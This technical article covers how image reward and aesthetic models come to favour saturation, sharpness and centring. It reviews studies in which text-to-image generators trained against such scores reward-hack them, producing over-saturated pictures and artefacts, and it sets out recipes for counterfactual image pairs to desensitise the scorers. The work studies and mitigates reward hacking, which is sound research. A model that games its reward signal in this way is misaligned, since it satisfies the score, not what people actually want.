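# Counterfactual image pairs for making aesthetic reward models less sensitive to saturation, sharpness, cropping and centring

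## How image rewards come to favour saturated, sharp and centred pictures

An image reward model is a learned function that takes an image, usually with its text prompt, and returns a single score that predicts human preference. An aesthetic predictor is a reward model that takes the image alone and scores how good it looks. Developers of text-to-image generators (systems that turn a written prompt into a picture) rely on these scores because people cannot rate millions of images by hand. However, the scores often rise with easily produced visual properties, such as strong colour, crisp edges or a subject in the middle of the frame, and a generator trained to raise the score will then supply more of those properties than people wanted. One remedy is to train the scorer on pairs of images that differ in only one such property, and to teach it that the difference should not affect the score.

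### What the scorers are and how they learn

Most of the common scorers start from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions by turning each into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor feeds CLIP's image embedding into a small neural network that outputs a rating. PickScore and HPSv2 score a picture by how closely its embedding matches the prompt's. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another image-and-text model, and the newer HPSv3 starts from a language model that accepts images.

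ImageReward draws on 137,000 human judgements and HPSv3 on 1.5 million annotated pairs. A reward model in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses about five million votes that visitors to the Arena leaderboard cast on images from more than 100 generators.

Developers use the scores to filter training data. Taylor, Agnew and Sap (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined about 1.2 billion images that the LAION predictor had selected from a larger web collection. Developers also use the scores to choose among samples, generating several pictures for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n. A third use is training generators, either by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which treats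 a high-scoring and a low-scoring output as a preferred and a rejected example. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) also lists evaluation among the uses, so a fault in a scorer can affect both the training and the testing of a generator.

The usual training objective for a reward model is the Bradley–Terry loss. Raters compare two images and pick one, and for each pair the model incurs a loss of

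−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number into a probability. In words, the gap between two scores stands for the probability that a person picks the first image, and the loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the choice that the person made. A gap of 0 means even odds and costs 0.69. A gap of 2 in the right direction means 88 per cent and costs 0.13, while the same gap in the wrong direction costs 2.13. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The loss has no term for the reason behind a choice, and anything that tends to differ between winners and losers can lower it.

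### How a shortcut forms

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of photographs of the same lake and always choose the better composed one, regardless of colour. Suppose also that photographers who compose well tend to give their pictures richer colours, so in 80 pairs the better composed picture has a saturation factor of 1.1 and the other has 0.9. In the remaining 20 pairs, these values are reversed. The reward model measures saturation exactly, but its composition detector identifies the better composed picture in only 75 of the 100 pairs, and its errors are unrelated to colour.

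Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss gives each clue a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds of being right. The composition detector's pick gets ln(75/25) = 1.10 points, and the more saturated picture gets ln(80/20) = 1.39. Because saturation has the larger weight, the model prefers the more saturated picture in every pair, even when the composition detector picks the other one. The model agrees with the raters on 80 per cent of new pairs of the same kind, which looks respectable, although it has only ranked the pictures by saturation.

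Saturation in this example is a shortcut, meaning an attribute that predicts the ratings in the training data but is not what the score is meant to measure. An attribute here is a measurable visual property that can change while the depicted content stays the same. A better composition detector would help only partly. If it were right in 99 pairs out of 100, its weight would be 4.60, enough to outweigh saturation when the two disagree, but saturation would still have a weight of 1.39.

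A generator trained against this score can move outside the range that people rated. Nobody rated a picture with a factor below 0.9 or above 1.1, so the ratings don't show what people think of a factor of 2.0. If the reward model extrapolates linearly, a picture at 2.0 scores about 6.2 points more than one at 1.1, while good composition can never add more than 1.10. Real scorers are not linear, but their training data don't constrain them outside the rated range either, and an optimiser can push pictures past the edge of that range if the score is still rising there. Raising the score without making the output better in people's judgement is called reward hacking. Best-of-n selection carries a milder risk of it, because it can only pick among pictures that the generator already makes.

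Unlike the raters in the lake example, real raters can introduce the shortcut themselves. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found this for faces in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. Their 47 participants ranked sets of four portraits presented as AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank the faces they found attractive higher, even when asked to judge fidelity. Mannering and colleagues then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and correlated the strength of each edit with the reward models' scores. "Attractive" correlated most strongly of the 40 for PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS, another preference model (0.49). Its correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, whose raters had instructions that stressed fidelity and agreement with the prompt, so what raters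 are asked to judge probably matters too.

### What generators do with the scores

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator, Janus-Pro, against four rewards for about 3,000 steps each and compared the results. One run used HPSv2, and another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that rewards a picture for containing the requested objects. A third used ORM, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether the picture matches the prompt, and the fourth combined HPSv2 with Grounding DINO.

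Training with HPSv2 produced vibrant backgrounds and striking colours, and many pictures were over-saturated and unrealistic. Adding the detector did not fix this. The saturation finding comes from looking at the pictures, not from measuring their colour. The detector and ORM, by contrast, produced simpler scenes built around the requested objects. During HPSv2 training, the HPSv2 score and a separate aesthetic score rose while measures of whether the right objects were present fell. Shortly after step 1,200, the metrics began to collapse.

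All four runs also produced structural faults, such as duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether the scorers penalise such faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image had visible artefacts and the other, for the same prompt, had none. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 84, which is worse than chance. ImageReward did best among the models trained only on preferences, at 68 per cent with ties counted as half.

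Hong and colleagues' own remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts a vision-language model to say whether a picture contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of the answer "no" as a reward. It needs only about 200 labelled images because an automatic procedure tunes the wording of the question rather than the model. It picked the clean image 80 per cent of the time. When they added it to the HPSv2 run, realism on a benchmark judged by GPT-4o rose from 0.45 to 0.58, and the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. They attribute the fall to less exaggerated colour. If they are right, GPT-4o was scoring saturated pictures higher, and the lower score is weak evidence that people would like the pictures less.

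The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* repeats the runs on a larger, seven-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, where the trade-off between aesthetics and realism is more pronounced. Training with HPSv2 alone raised the aesthetic score from 0.55 to 0.65 but lowered realism from 0.55 to 0.47. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.66. However, ArtifactReward supplements HPSv2 without changing whatever weight HPSv2 gives to colour.

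Over-saturation also affects models other than Janus-Pro. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), the HPSv2 score kept rising while the pictures became severely over-saturated around step 160. *FAIL* (2026) describes the same result for the newer HPSv3, along with unnatural fine-grained texture, so a larger set of ratings has not removed the problem. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports a collapse towards recurring styles, colours and visual templates, and *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports people appearing in scenes that did not call for them and a drift towards anime. The predictors have biases even before optimisation starts. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) found that the LAION predictor gave disproportionately high scores to anime and casual snapshots. Much of this evidence consists of example pictures in papers that go on to propose a fix, where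 researchers have good reason to show the worst cases. The examples are good evidence that the failure happens, but they don't reliably show how often.

### The direction depends on the scorer

*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that not every reward model errs towards vivid colour. The study tested nine reward models on inpainting, the task of filling in a masked region of a picture. It used two generators, BrushNet, which produces vibrant pictures, and FLUX.1 Fill, which produces plainer ones. For each prompt, the generator produced 16 candidates, and the best and worst under a given reward model became one training pair for DPO. The runs in the main comparison therefore differed only in the reward model.

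Generators trained on HPSv2's choices made bright, intricate, vividly coloured pictures, while those trained on PickScore's choices made dim, simple, muted ones. The sequel, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), measured this difference by having GPT-4 score the outputs for brightness, composition and colour. In the table, "Ensemble" means all nine reward models combined.

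| Generator | Property | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on the ensemble | Trained on PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | brightness | 79.2 | 78.2 | 73.5 |
| BrushNet | composition | 83.0 | 80.9 | 75.0 |
| BrushNet | colour | 81.3 | 78.5 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | brightness | 76.6 | 76.4 | 76.1 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | composition | 74.5 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | colour | 71.0 | 70.5 | 69.8 |

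The order is the same in every row, and a second judge, Qwen3-VL, reproduced it. The size of the colour gap between HPSv2 and PickScore varies, however, from almost 11 points on BrushNet to about one on FLUX.1 Fill. The comparison has no row for the untrained generators, so we cannot tell whether PickScore reduced colour or increased it less than HPSv2 did. The settings that Yuan and colleagues eventually chose for BrushNet also gave HPSv2 a learning rate a hundred times that of PickScore. If the table's results come from those settings, some of the gap reflects how much each run changed the generator.

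Whether a reward model's bias does harm depends on how the generator's pictures look before training. Training with HPSv2 made BrushNet's already vibrant pictures garish, but improved the plain ones from FLUX.1 Fill. On one benchmark, GPT-4's overall score for BrushNet rose from 79.4 to 79.9 with HPSv2 and to 82.7 with PickScore, whereas FLUX.1 Fill scored slightly higher with HPSv2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2). As HPSv2 training data increased, the reward models' scores kept rising while GPT-4's fell. GPT-4 is itself a model, but it agreed with human raters in 86 per cent of comparisons, slightly more often than any of the reward models tested with it.

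To see whether the training ratings explained the difference between the scorers, Yuan and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from each scorer's training set and had GPT-4 score the winners and losers. In HPSv2's data, the winners beat the losers by 4.1 points on colour, 3.6 on composition and 1.4 on brightness. In PickScore's data, the gaps were −0.2, 0.2 and 0.0. As in the lake example, the ratings account well for HPSv2's preferences. They account less well for PickScore's preference for muted pictures, which needs some further cause because ratings with no colour gap should produce a scorer that is indifferent to colour.

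Some of the nine reward models have opposite biases, which is a reason to average their rankings. The ensemble ranks the 16 candidates under each model, averages the ranks, and uses the best and worst candidates as the training pair. It performed well more consistently across generators and benchmarks than any single reward model. With tuned settings, it raised FLUX.1 Fill's score from GPT-4 from 83.9 to 87.6.

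In the sequel, Yuan and colleagues compared the plain ensemble with calibrated versions, whose training objective also accounts for how far apart the combined scores of the two images are. The plain ensemble did better on most of the public reward models but worse when judged by GPT-4 (87.6 against 88.5), which they interpreted as leftover reward hacking. Their own calibrated version amplified the biases that the reward models share, so they had to give extra weight to two general image-and-text models to offset this. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the models share, though it can cancel opposing ones, such as a preference for vivid colour in one model and for muted colour in another.

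*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) associates HPSv2 with reddish tones, PickScore with purple images and ImageReward with overexposed regions. It also cites earlier findings that these scorers favour smooth pictures with little detail, which complicates the claim that image rewards favour sharpness.

### Sharpness and centring

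The evidence on sharpness is mixed. *NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening among the known results of optimising PickScore or HPS, and the unnatural texture under HPSv3 is consistent with that. *Position* (2025), a critique of universal standards of beauty in image models, took photographs with deliberate motion blur or grain and generated a clean counterpart to each. HPSv3 strongly favoured the clean versions, even when the prompt asked for the blur or grain. But a generated picture differs from a photograph in many ways besides sharpness, so the test shows a general preference for polish.

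*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a study of systems that show clothes on a person, found that rewarding images with a single holistic score led to more saturation and contrast. Using a checklist of pass-or-fail criteria instead led to blurred fabric, probably because a smooth surface offers fewer details to get wrong. Anyone who wants to correct a scorer for sharpness therefore has to measure whether that scorer favours too much sharpness or too little.

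Evidence that image rewards favour centred pictures is thinner than for saturation or sharpness, and all of it is indirect. The best evidence concerns CLIP, on which LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore and HPSv2 are all built (Xu, 2026, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*). In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well 17 models of the CLIP family named the objects in simple photographs. All 17 were less accurate when the main object was off-centre, by 17.5 to 56 percentage points. The accuracy of OpenAI's larger CLIP model fell from 94 to 77 per cent.

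Those photographs also differed in how the objects were arranged, so Chew and colleagues built a more controlled test, in which an object of fixed size sits either in the central cell of a grid or in its outer ring. The gap remained. They trace it to the step that pools the whole picture into one embedding, which loses information about objects near the edge. Standard preprocessing can remove more of this information, because it crops a wide picture to its central square before the model receives it.

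This could become a centring bias. If the embedding doesn't capture a subject near the edge, the picture appears to match its prompt less well and scores lower. But Chew and colleagues tested recognition rather than preference, and later training on human ratings may weaken or strengthen the effect. The ratings could also add a centring bias of their own, since photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

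Sheng, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CropReward*, collected 106,995 human comparisons among different crops of the same 1,019 photographs and checked how well existing scorers reproduced the human ranking. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, ImageReward reached a rank correlation of 0.21 on general scenes and 0.24 on portraits, and HPSv3 reached 0.18 and 0.27. Simply measuring how much a crop overlaps with crops drawn by experts gave 0.62 and 0.66. ImageReward and HPSv3 therefore rank crops poorly, but the correlations don't show whether their errors favour centred subjects. The object-centred scenes that Hong and colleagues saw are weak evidence of a centring bias too, because they came from rewards for matching the prompt and had more to do with what the picture contained than with where things were placed. A direct test would slide one subject across an otherwise unchanged picture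 and record the score at each position.

That kind of test needs a counterfactual pair, which is two images with the same content that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. An example is a photograph of a lake and the same photograph with its saturation multiplied by 1.3. Desensitising a reward model means training it with such pairs until changing the chosen attribute affects its score little or not at all. It is hard to do this without also weakening the model's response to differences that people do care about.

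## Deciding which visual changes should leave the score unchanged

Saturation, sharpness and framing are only partly shortcuts, because people do care about them. Kong, Shen and colleagues (2016), in *Photo Aesthetics Ranking Network with Attributes and Content Adaptation*, consulted professional photographers before choosing eleven attributes for AADB, a collection of 10,000 photographs that paid online workers rated for beauty. The attributes include vivid colour, motion blur, shallow depth of field (a sharp subject against a blurred background) and the rule of thirds, the advice to place a subject a third of the way across the frame instead of in the middle. A score unaffected by any of these would leave out qualities that photographers work hard to get right.

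More of an attribute isn't always better, though. Kong and colleagues observed that vivid colour and the rule of thirds matter a great deal in landscapes but not in close-up portraits. They illustrate this with example photographs, and adapting their model to content helped modestly, raising the rank correlation between its scores and human ratings from 0.652 to 0.674. Tastes also seem to differ between groups of raters. A model trained on AVA, an older collection from a photography contest website, reached a correlation of only 0.32 on AADB, against 0.68 for one trained on AADB itself. The two collections also contain different photographs, so taste may explain only some of that gap. Still, a decision that an attribute should not affect the score is specific to particular kinds of picture and a particular audience.

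### Four possible targets

Let r(x, p) be the score of picture x with prompt p, and let E_d(x) be a copy of x with one attribute changed by an amount d, called the dose. For saturation, d is the factor that multiplies the colour, so d = 1 leaves the picture unchanged.

Full invariance means that r(E_d(x), p) = r(x, p) for every picture, prompt and dose. It is the easiest target to state and test, and it prevents a generator from raising its score by adding colour. But it also gives greyscale and neon copies the same score as the original, so the generator isn't penalised if it drifts towards either of them for some other reason.

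Invariance within a range of doses applies the same equation only while d lies between two limits, say 0.8 and 1.25. Outside them, the scorer keeps the response it learned from the ratings. This preserves people's dislike of badly faded prints, if the ratings included some, but it can also preserve the shortcut. In the lake example, the score rose by about 0.69 points for every 0.1 of saturation. If training removed this effect only up to 1.25, a picture at 2.0 would still score 5.2 points more than one at 1.25, which is nearly five times what good composition can add.

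The range also needs a fixed starting point. If multiplying the saturation by 1.25 never changed any picture's score, the step could be repeated without changing the score. Three steps would nearly double the saturation, and with enough steps the limited target would become full invariance. For a photograph, the starting point can be the unedited original. A generated picture has no original, so the limits have to refer to the measured level of the attribute in the picture itself.

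One option is to give both versions of an image the same score unless the prompt asks for the attribute that differs between them. The more saturated version would then have to score higher if the user asks for vivid colours, and lower if the user asks for muted ones. This gives users control, but it requires a reward model that takes the prompt as input, which rules out the LAION predictor and any other aesthetic predictor that scores the image alone. It also brings back the incentive to oversaturate whenever a prompt asks for vivid colours, because the rule sets no upper limit on saturation.

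Penalising only extremes keeps scores tied while the attribute stays within set limits, and lowers the score further the more the attribute moves beyond them. This discourages optimisation from pushing the attribute to extremes. However, someone has to decide where the extremes begin, and an extreme picture will score badly even when the user wants one.

### Hard cases

The four pairs below test these targets. The preferred versions are guesses about what most people would choose. "Old bias" means however the scorer responded before desensitising.

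| Pair | Probable preference | Full invariance | Range of doses | Unless the prompt asks | Penalty at extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harbour in fog, and a vivid copy | muted | tie | tie at mild doses, old bias at strong ones | tie, unless the scorer infers muted colour from "fog" | tie, because the level is ordinary for photographs |
| A soft-focus portrait that the user requested, and a sharp copy | soft | tie | tie at mild doses, old bias at strong ones | soft wins | sharp wins if the blur is strong |
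| A street with half a litter bin at the edge, and a crop without the bin | cropped | tie | tie | tie | tie |
| A small figure at the edge of an empty sea, and a copy with the figure centred | off-centre | tie | old bias | tie, unless the user asked for empty space | centred wins |

The fog scene is difficult because muted colour is part of what fog looks like. Its vivid copy may be no more saturated than an ordinary picture of a market, so limits based on photographs in general won't rule it out. The limits would have to depend on the content, which fits what Kong and colleagues observed about landscapes and portraits.

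No choice of limits would fix the street scene. The crop might remove only five per cent of the picture's width, which all four targets treat as a tie, but it also removes an object. The two versions therefore have different content and aren't a proper counterfactual pair. Such pairs are best left out of the training set.

For the portrait, only the prompt-dependent target gives the right answer, and only because the user asked for soft focus in the prompt. Photographers use soft focus deliberately whether or not a caption mentions it. For the lone figure, as for a strongly blurred portrait, full invariance does better than a penalty at extremes. Full invariance gives no credit for the empty sea, but it removes any bonus for centring, whereas the penalty would lower the score because the subject is near the edge.

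### Where people draw the line

Experiments are needed to find out how far an attribute can change before people mind. For colour and sharpness, Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025) provide some of the most useful evidence in *Aesthetics Without Semantics*. They collected 5,684 photographs of natural scenery, excluding people, animals and man-made objects so that ratings would depend less on what the pictures meant. Forty students edited some of the photographs with sliders for lightness, contrast, colour, noise, blur, cropping and a few other properties. They made 919 pictures as beautiful as they could and 872 as ugly as they could. Software applied the recorded "uglifying" edits at random to another 2,951. More than 10,000 online raters scored the originals and the edited pictures from 1 to 5, with 100 ratings for each picture.

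Among the unedited photographs, the more colourful ones received higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.20 for a simple measure of colourfulness and 0.36 for one designed to match human perception. When Parraga and colleagues added the edited pictures, the first correlation fell to −0.22 and the second to about zero. The students had made pictures ugly both by draining the colour and by exaggerating it, and the ugly pictures form two clusters, one at low saturation and one at high. Similarly, focus had almost no correlation with the ratings, and the students had spoiled pictures both by blurring and by sharpening them.

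This is good evidence for a penalty at both extremes. It gives less support for scoring moderate changes as ties, because people rated colourful scenery higher within the ordinary range, and a scorer that ignores moderate changes would miss some of that preference. But the correlation compares different photographs, and people may like a sunset more than a grey afternoon for reasons besides its colour. The edited pictures don't isolate the effect of saturation either, since a student could change several settings on the same picture. Finding the limits for saturation would require ratings of the same scene at several saturation levels, with everything else unchanged.

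Such comparisons do exist for framing. Sheng and colleagues tested existing scorers against the human judgements in *CropReward*, which cover 14 crops of each photograph and the uncropped original. Twenty graduate students who specialise in aesthetics and composition compared all 105 pairs for each photograph, and they could call a pair equivalent. Five AI models judged each pair first, and the number of annotators depended on how much the models disagreed, from two if they were unanimous to as many as six if they were badly split. When the annotators disagreed, one more person reviewed the pair, and the majority decided.

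Sheng and colleagues do not report the overall share of ties in this benchmark or how often annotators agreed. They do report ties in a separate user study of their own cropping model, in which five people judged each of 3,000 pairs of crops and the majority result was a tie for only 0.6 per cent of pairs. Majority voting hides some individual ties, and the crops came from competing methods that may frame a scene quite differently. Even so, the figure is strong evidence against full invariance to framing. It is weaker evidence about very small shifts. The photographs drawn from the benchmark also provide no evidence about images that hardly need cropping, because Sheng and colleagues had removed about half of the candidate photographs on the grounds that cropping would barely improve them or would do harm.

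The amount a crop removes is a poor guide to whether it is harmless. GPT-5.5's crops kept about 72 per cent of the picture and had the highest average score. Two other methods, which kept about 87 per cent and about 25 per cent, scored lower. Even the best methods sometimes produced crops that people liked less than the original. A limit such as "remove no more than a tenth" would therefore allow some crops that people mind and exclude some that they don't.

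The quality of a crop also depends on what it leaves out. Sheng and colleagues trained a version of their reward model that was given only the crop, and its rank correlation with the human scores was 0.61 on general scenes and 0.62 on portraits, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 for the version that was also given the original. A reward model for text-to-image generation always has this disadvantage, because a generated picture has no wider original to compare it with.

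Ties are the most useful evidence for deciding which changes a model should ignore, but dataset builders often discard them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment*, had ten annotators compare pairs of similar pictures, including different crops of one photograph, and allowed them to answer that the two were indistinguishable. They then filtered out the pairs without a clear order. That makes sense for a dataset of rankings, but it treats two different situations the same way. If all ten annotators have no preference between two versions, a change of that size in the attribute doesn't matter. If five firmly prefer one version and five the other, the change matters to them but they disagree about which version is better, and the tie exists only in the average. Someone deciding how large a change the model should ignore would want to know which of these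 had happened.

### The same edits as faults to punish

Other researchers have done the opposite with some of the same edits, training models to be sensitive to them. Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Image Aesthetic Assessment via Self-Supervised Feature Learning*, argued that certain edits very likely make a photograph worse, and that stronger edits do more harm. They chose ten, including Gaussian blur, noise, JPEG compression and changes of exposure. Without using human ratings, they trained a network to identify which edit had been applied to an image patch and how strongly. For most of the edits, this training also taught the network to represent the original as closer to a mildly edited copy than to a strongly edited one.

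A simple classifier then used the network's features to sort photographs into good and bad. Its accuracy, averaged over the network's layers, was 80.0 per cent on AVA and 66.3 per cent on AADB. With features learned from more conventional training on object labels, it was 79.2 and 64.9 per cent. Sensitivity to the edits therefore seems to help a little to predict what people like. Blur contributed least, since leaving it out lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Sheng, Dong and colleagues suspect that edits of this sort sometimes produce pictures that are not clearly worse.

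They did not include saturation among the ten edits, but they cite earlier experiments in which varying brightness, contrast or saturation during training made aesthetic models less accurate. This practice, called data augmentation, changes the picture and keeps its rating, so it pushes a model towards full invariance. The loss of accuracy is ambiguous evidence against that target, because a fall in accuracy on ordinary test photographs can mean that the model has stopped using either something people care about or a shortcut. In the lake example, a model that ignored saturation would agree with the raters on 75 per cent of pairs instead of 80, but it would be the better model because it would be judging composition.

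Sheng, Dong and colleagues also left out the rule of thirds because, they explain, composition is harder to manipulate automatically than blur and generally depends on what the picture shows. The litter bin and the lone figure raise the same difficulty.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use DPO to refine *ColorFLUX*, a system that colours old black-and-white photographs. In each training pair, the preferred picture is a good colour photograph, and the rejected one is the same photograph with a random combination of altered brightness, reduced contrast and reduced saturation. A desensitising dataset could contain the same two files, labelled as equally good. Both labels can be right, because fading is damage in an old photograph that someone wants restored, while muted colour in a newly generated picture may be a matter of style.

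Li and colleagues warn that a model trained on a wide range of edits all at once may overfit to simple colour preferences, such as avoiding heavy saturation, and neglect finer adjustments, such as adding slightly more colour to liven up a picture. They therefore begin with large doses and move to smaller ones. To compare the two schedules, they had a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, score the results on 50 real old photographs:

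| Training | Richness of colour | Plausibility of colour |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 67.8 | 79.6 |
| All doses at once | 77.8 | 82.4 |
| Large doses, then small | 80.4 | 81.6 |

Training on large doses first and then small ones made the colours richer and slightly less plausible than training on all doses at once. The pairs may be partly responsible, because every saturation edit reduces saturation and no picture loses a comparison for having too much colour. Pairs that change an attribute in only one direction can teach the model a new shortcut even as they correct an existing fault.

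A developer can treat a strong edit as a fault and a weak version of the same edit as neutral. A badly faded copy should rank below the original both under Li and colleagues' labels and under a scheme that penalises only extreme edits. The two approaches conflict on small edits, where the developer has to decide whether slightly duller colour is a defect or a neutral variation.

### When the user wants blur or darkness

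Any such decision sets a standard for everyone who uses the scorer. *Position* argues that applying one universal taste overrides people who deliberately ask for something else, such as an artist who wants a blurred, dark or unpleasant picture. To test this, the researchers had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request qualities that raters usually mark down. Image generators then made a picture from each original caption and each rewritten one. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, so the picture made from that caption should usually have scored higher. A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with human ones, decided which picture actually fitted that caption better.

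HPSv3 gave the better-fitting picture the higher score in only 38.1 per cent of cases, which is worse than guessing. The figures were 56.5 per cent for HPSv2.1, 76.2 for ImageReward and 85.1 for PickScore. BLIP-L, an image-and-text model with no preference training, reached 96.5 per cent, so the captions were simple enough for a model of that kind to match with pictures. PickScore was trained on human preferences and still favoured the better-fitting picture in most cases, which suggests that preference training need not make a model score against the user's request as often as HPSv3 does.

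The same paper's comparison of deliberately imperfect photographs with clean generated counterparts supports the same conclusion. Across 2,928 photographs, HPSv3, whose scores mostly lie between 0 and 15, scored the clean version 5.90 points higher on average. The gap was around 8 points for intentional blur and for extremes of exposure. The result with the rewritten captions is stronger evidence because both pictures in that comparison were generated.

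*Position* attributes part of the problem to how HPSv3's developers selected their data. Annotators first had to agree with professional artists 80 per cent of the time, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95 per cent. Unusual tastes would appear mainly as disagreement, which this procedure discards, much as Yang and colleagues' filter does.

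*Position* also answers two objections. The first is that blur and similar effects are technical flaws and have little to do with art. The paper accepts that low clarity might count as a flaw, but not unusual colour, lighting or emotion, and adds that photographers often use blur to convey movement or feeling. The second is that a default which pleases most people is a practical choice. *Position* allows such a default as long as a user's request for something different overrides it, and names Google's Nano Banana as a generator that can already produce both kinds of picture. In a conference poster on the same work, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) propose letting users set how strongly general preferences apply.

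The argument is convincing when the user has stated a preference, but it doesn't support full invariance. If HPSv3 ignored blur, a blurred picture and an otherwise identical sharp one would get the same score, so a generator would get no extra reward for supplying the blur a user requested. The requested version has to score higher. When the user hasn't stated a preference, any scoring rule sets a default, including one that scores both versions equally.

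For saturation and overall sharpness, the most defensible rule is to leave the score unchanged at moderate levels and lower it towards both extremes, except when the prompt calls for a particular look. An aesthetic predictor doesn't see the prompt, so it can't make this exception, and its developers would do better to keep the penalties mild. The limits should be based on human ratings at several levels of saturation and sharpness, and should vary with the kind of scene. Framing needs a narrower rule. It is reasonable to leave the score unchanged after a small shift that keeps the same things in the picture and preserves their relationship, but a subject's closeness to the edge should not count as an extreme.

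## Making the pairs: saturation, sharpness, cropping and centring

To make a counterfactual pair, a developer edits a picture and keeps both versions. The edit has to be clean and large enough to remain after the scorer processes the picture. The table gives a recipe for each of the four attributes. The edit sizes are starting points until developers can use human ratings to set proper limits.

| Attribute | Start from | Operation | Starting doses | Measure of the result | Typical failure |
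|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | a picture with few extreme colours | move each pixel away from its grey value, or towards it | 0.67 to 1.5 times the colour | colourfulness | clipped colours, changed brightness |
| Sharpness | a large, clean picture, shrunk to its final size | strengthen or weaken the fine detail | 0.67 to 1.5 times the detail | differences between neighbouring pixels | halos, noise |
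| Cropping | a picture with nothing important at its edges | cut a smaller window, with the subject in the same relative place | 2 to 10 per cent off each dimension | share of the width kept | lost objects, a larger subject |
| Centring | a picture wider than the final frame | cut two windows of the same size | subject moved by 5 to 25 per cent of the width | distance of the subject from the middle | different strips at the edges |

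### Saturation

A pixel consists of three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Its grey value is a weighted average of them,

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B,

with the largest weight on green because the eye is most sensitive to it. The saturation edit replaces each of the three numbers, I, with

I′ = Y + α(I − Y),

where α is the dose. At α = 0 all three numbers equal Y and the picture is greyscale, and above 1 the colours move further from grey. The weights add up to 1, so Y itself stays the same as long as no number leaves the permitted range.

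An orange pixel with RGB values (200, 100, 50) has a grey value, Y, of 124.2. At α = 1.5 it becomes about (238, 88, 13), and Y is unchanged. At α = 2 the formula gives (276, 76, −24), which is outside the 0–255 range, so the software clips it to (255, 76, 0). Clipping lowers the grey value to 120.7 and moves the hue from 20 degrees on the colour wheel to about 18, which is slightly redder. At α = 3 the grey value falls to 106.5 and the hue to 12 degrees. A large α therefore makes this orange darker and redder as well as more saturated. It can also flatten the shading, because clipping can give neighbouring pixels the same value where they used to differ.

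This pixel starts to clip at α = 1.67, when its blue value reaches 0. Fading never causes clipping, because it moves every value towards a grey that is already within range. Vivid pictures clip first, but leaving them out would remove examples of the colours the scorer tends to rate too highly. A developer can keep them and only fade them, because a vivid picture and its copy at α = 0.67 differ by the same ratio as a muted picture and its copy at α = 1.5.

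Even without clipping, the formula changes how light the pixel looks. CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look equally large, separates lightness (L\*, from 0 to 100) from two colour channels (a\* and b\*). The edit at α = 1.5 raises the orange pixel's L\* from 53.6 to 57.2, although Y stays the same. This side effect of 3.6 is not negligible, since the smallest lightness change Xu used to probe image scorers was 5.

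Multiplying a\* and b\* by 1.5 instead keeps L\* at 53.6 and gives roughly (225, 79, 0). But this method exceeds the displayable range sooner, at a factor of about 1.4 for this pixel, so the result at 1.5 is slightly clipped. For doses within that range, CIELAB gives the cleaner pair.

Lin, Hosu and Saupe (2020), in *DeepFL-IQA*, describe both the CIELAB edit and a third option. They built KADID-10k by distorting 81 photographs in 25 ways, at five strengths each. The third option is one of these distortions, which multiplies saturation in HSV, a colour space that describes a pixel by its hue, saturation and largest channel value. HSV is a poor choice for counterfactual pairs because changing the saturation holds the largest channel value constant. Removing all saturation from the orange pixel in HSV gives (200, 200, 200), a light grey, whereas the grey-value formula gives a mid-grey of 124,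 so the two versions in an HSV pair would differ in brightness as much as in colour.

*Refine-IQA* (2025) trains a model to recognise visible damage in photographs. It scales saturation in both HSV and YCbCr, a space that stores the grey value separately from two colour channels. Scaling in YCbCr is algebraically equivalent to the formula above.

A common measure of colourfulness, by Hasler and Süsstrunk, is a quick test for clipping. It combines the average and the spread of the differences between colour channels, and the grey-value formula multiplies all of those differences by α. An unclipped copy at α = 1.5 therefore scores 1.5 times as high as the original, apart from rounding. If the increase is smaller, some colours were clipped.

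### Sharpness

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, and its width, σ, says how far the averaging reaches in pixels. Write G\*I for the blurred copy of picture I. The difference I − G\*I is then the fine detail that blurring removes. Unsharp masking, the standard way to sharpen a picture, adds some of that detail a second time:

I′ = I + λ(I − G\*I).

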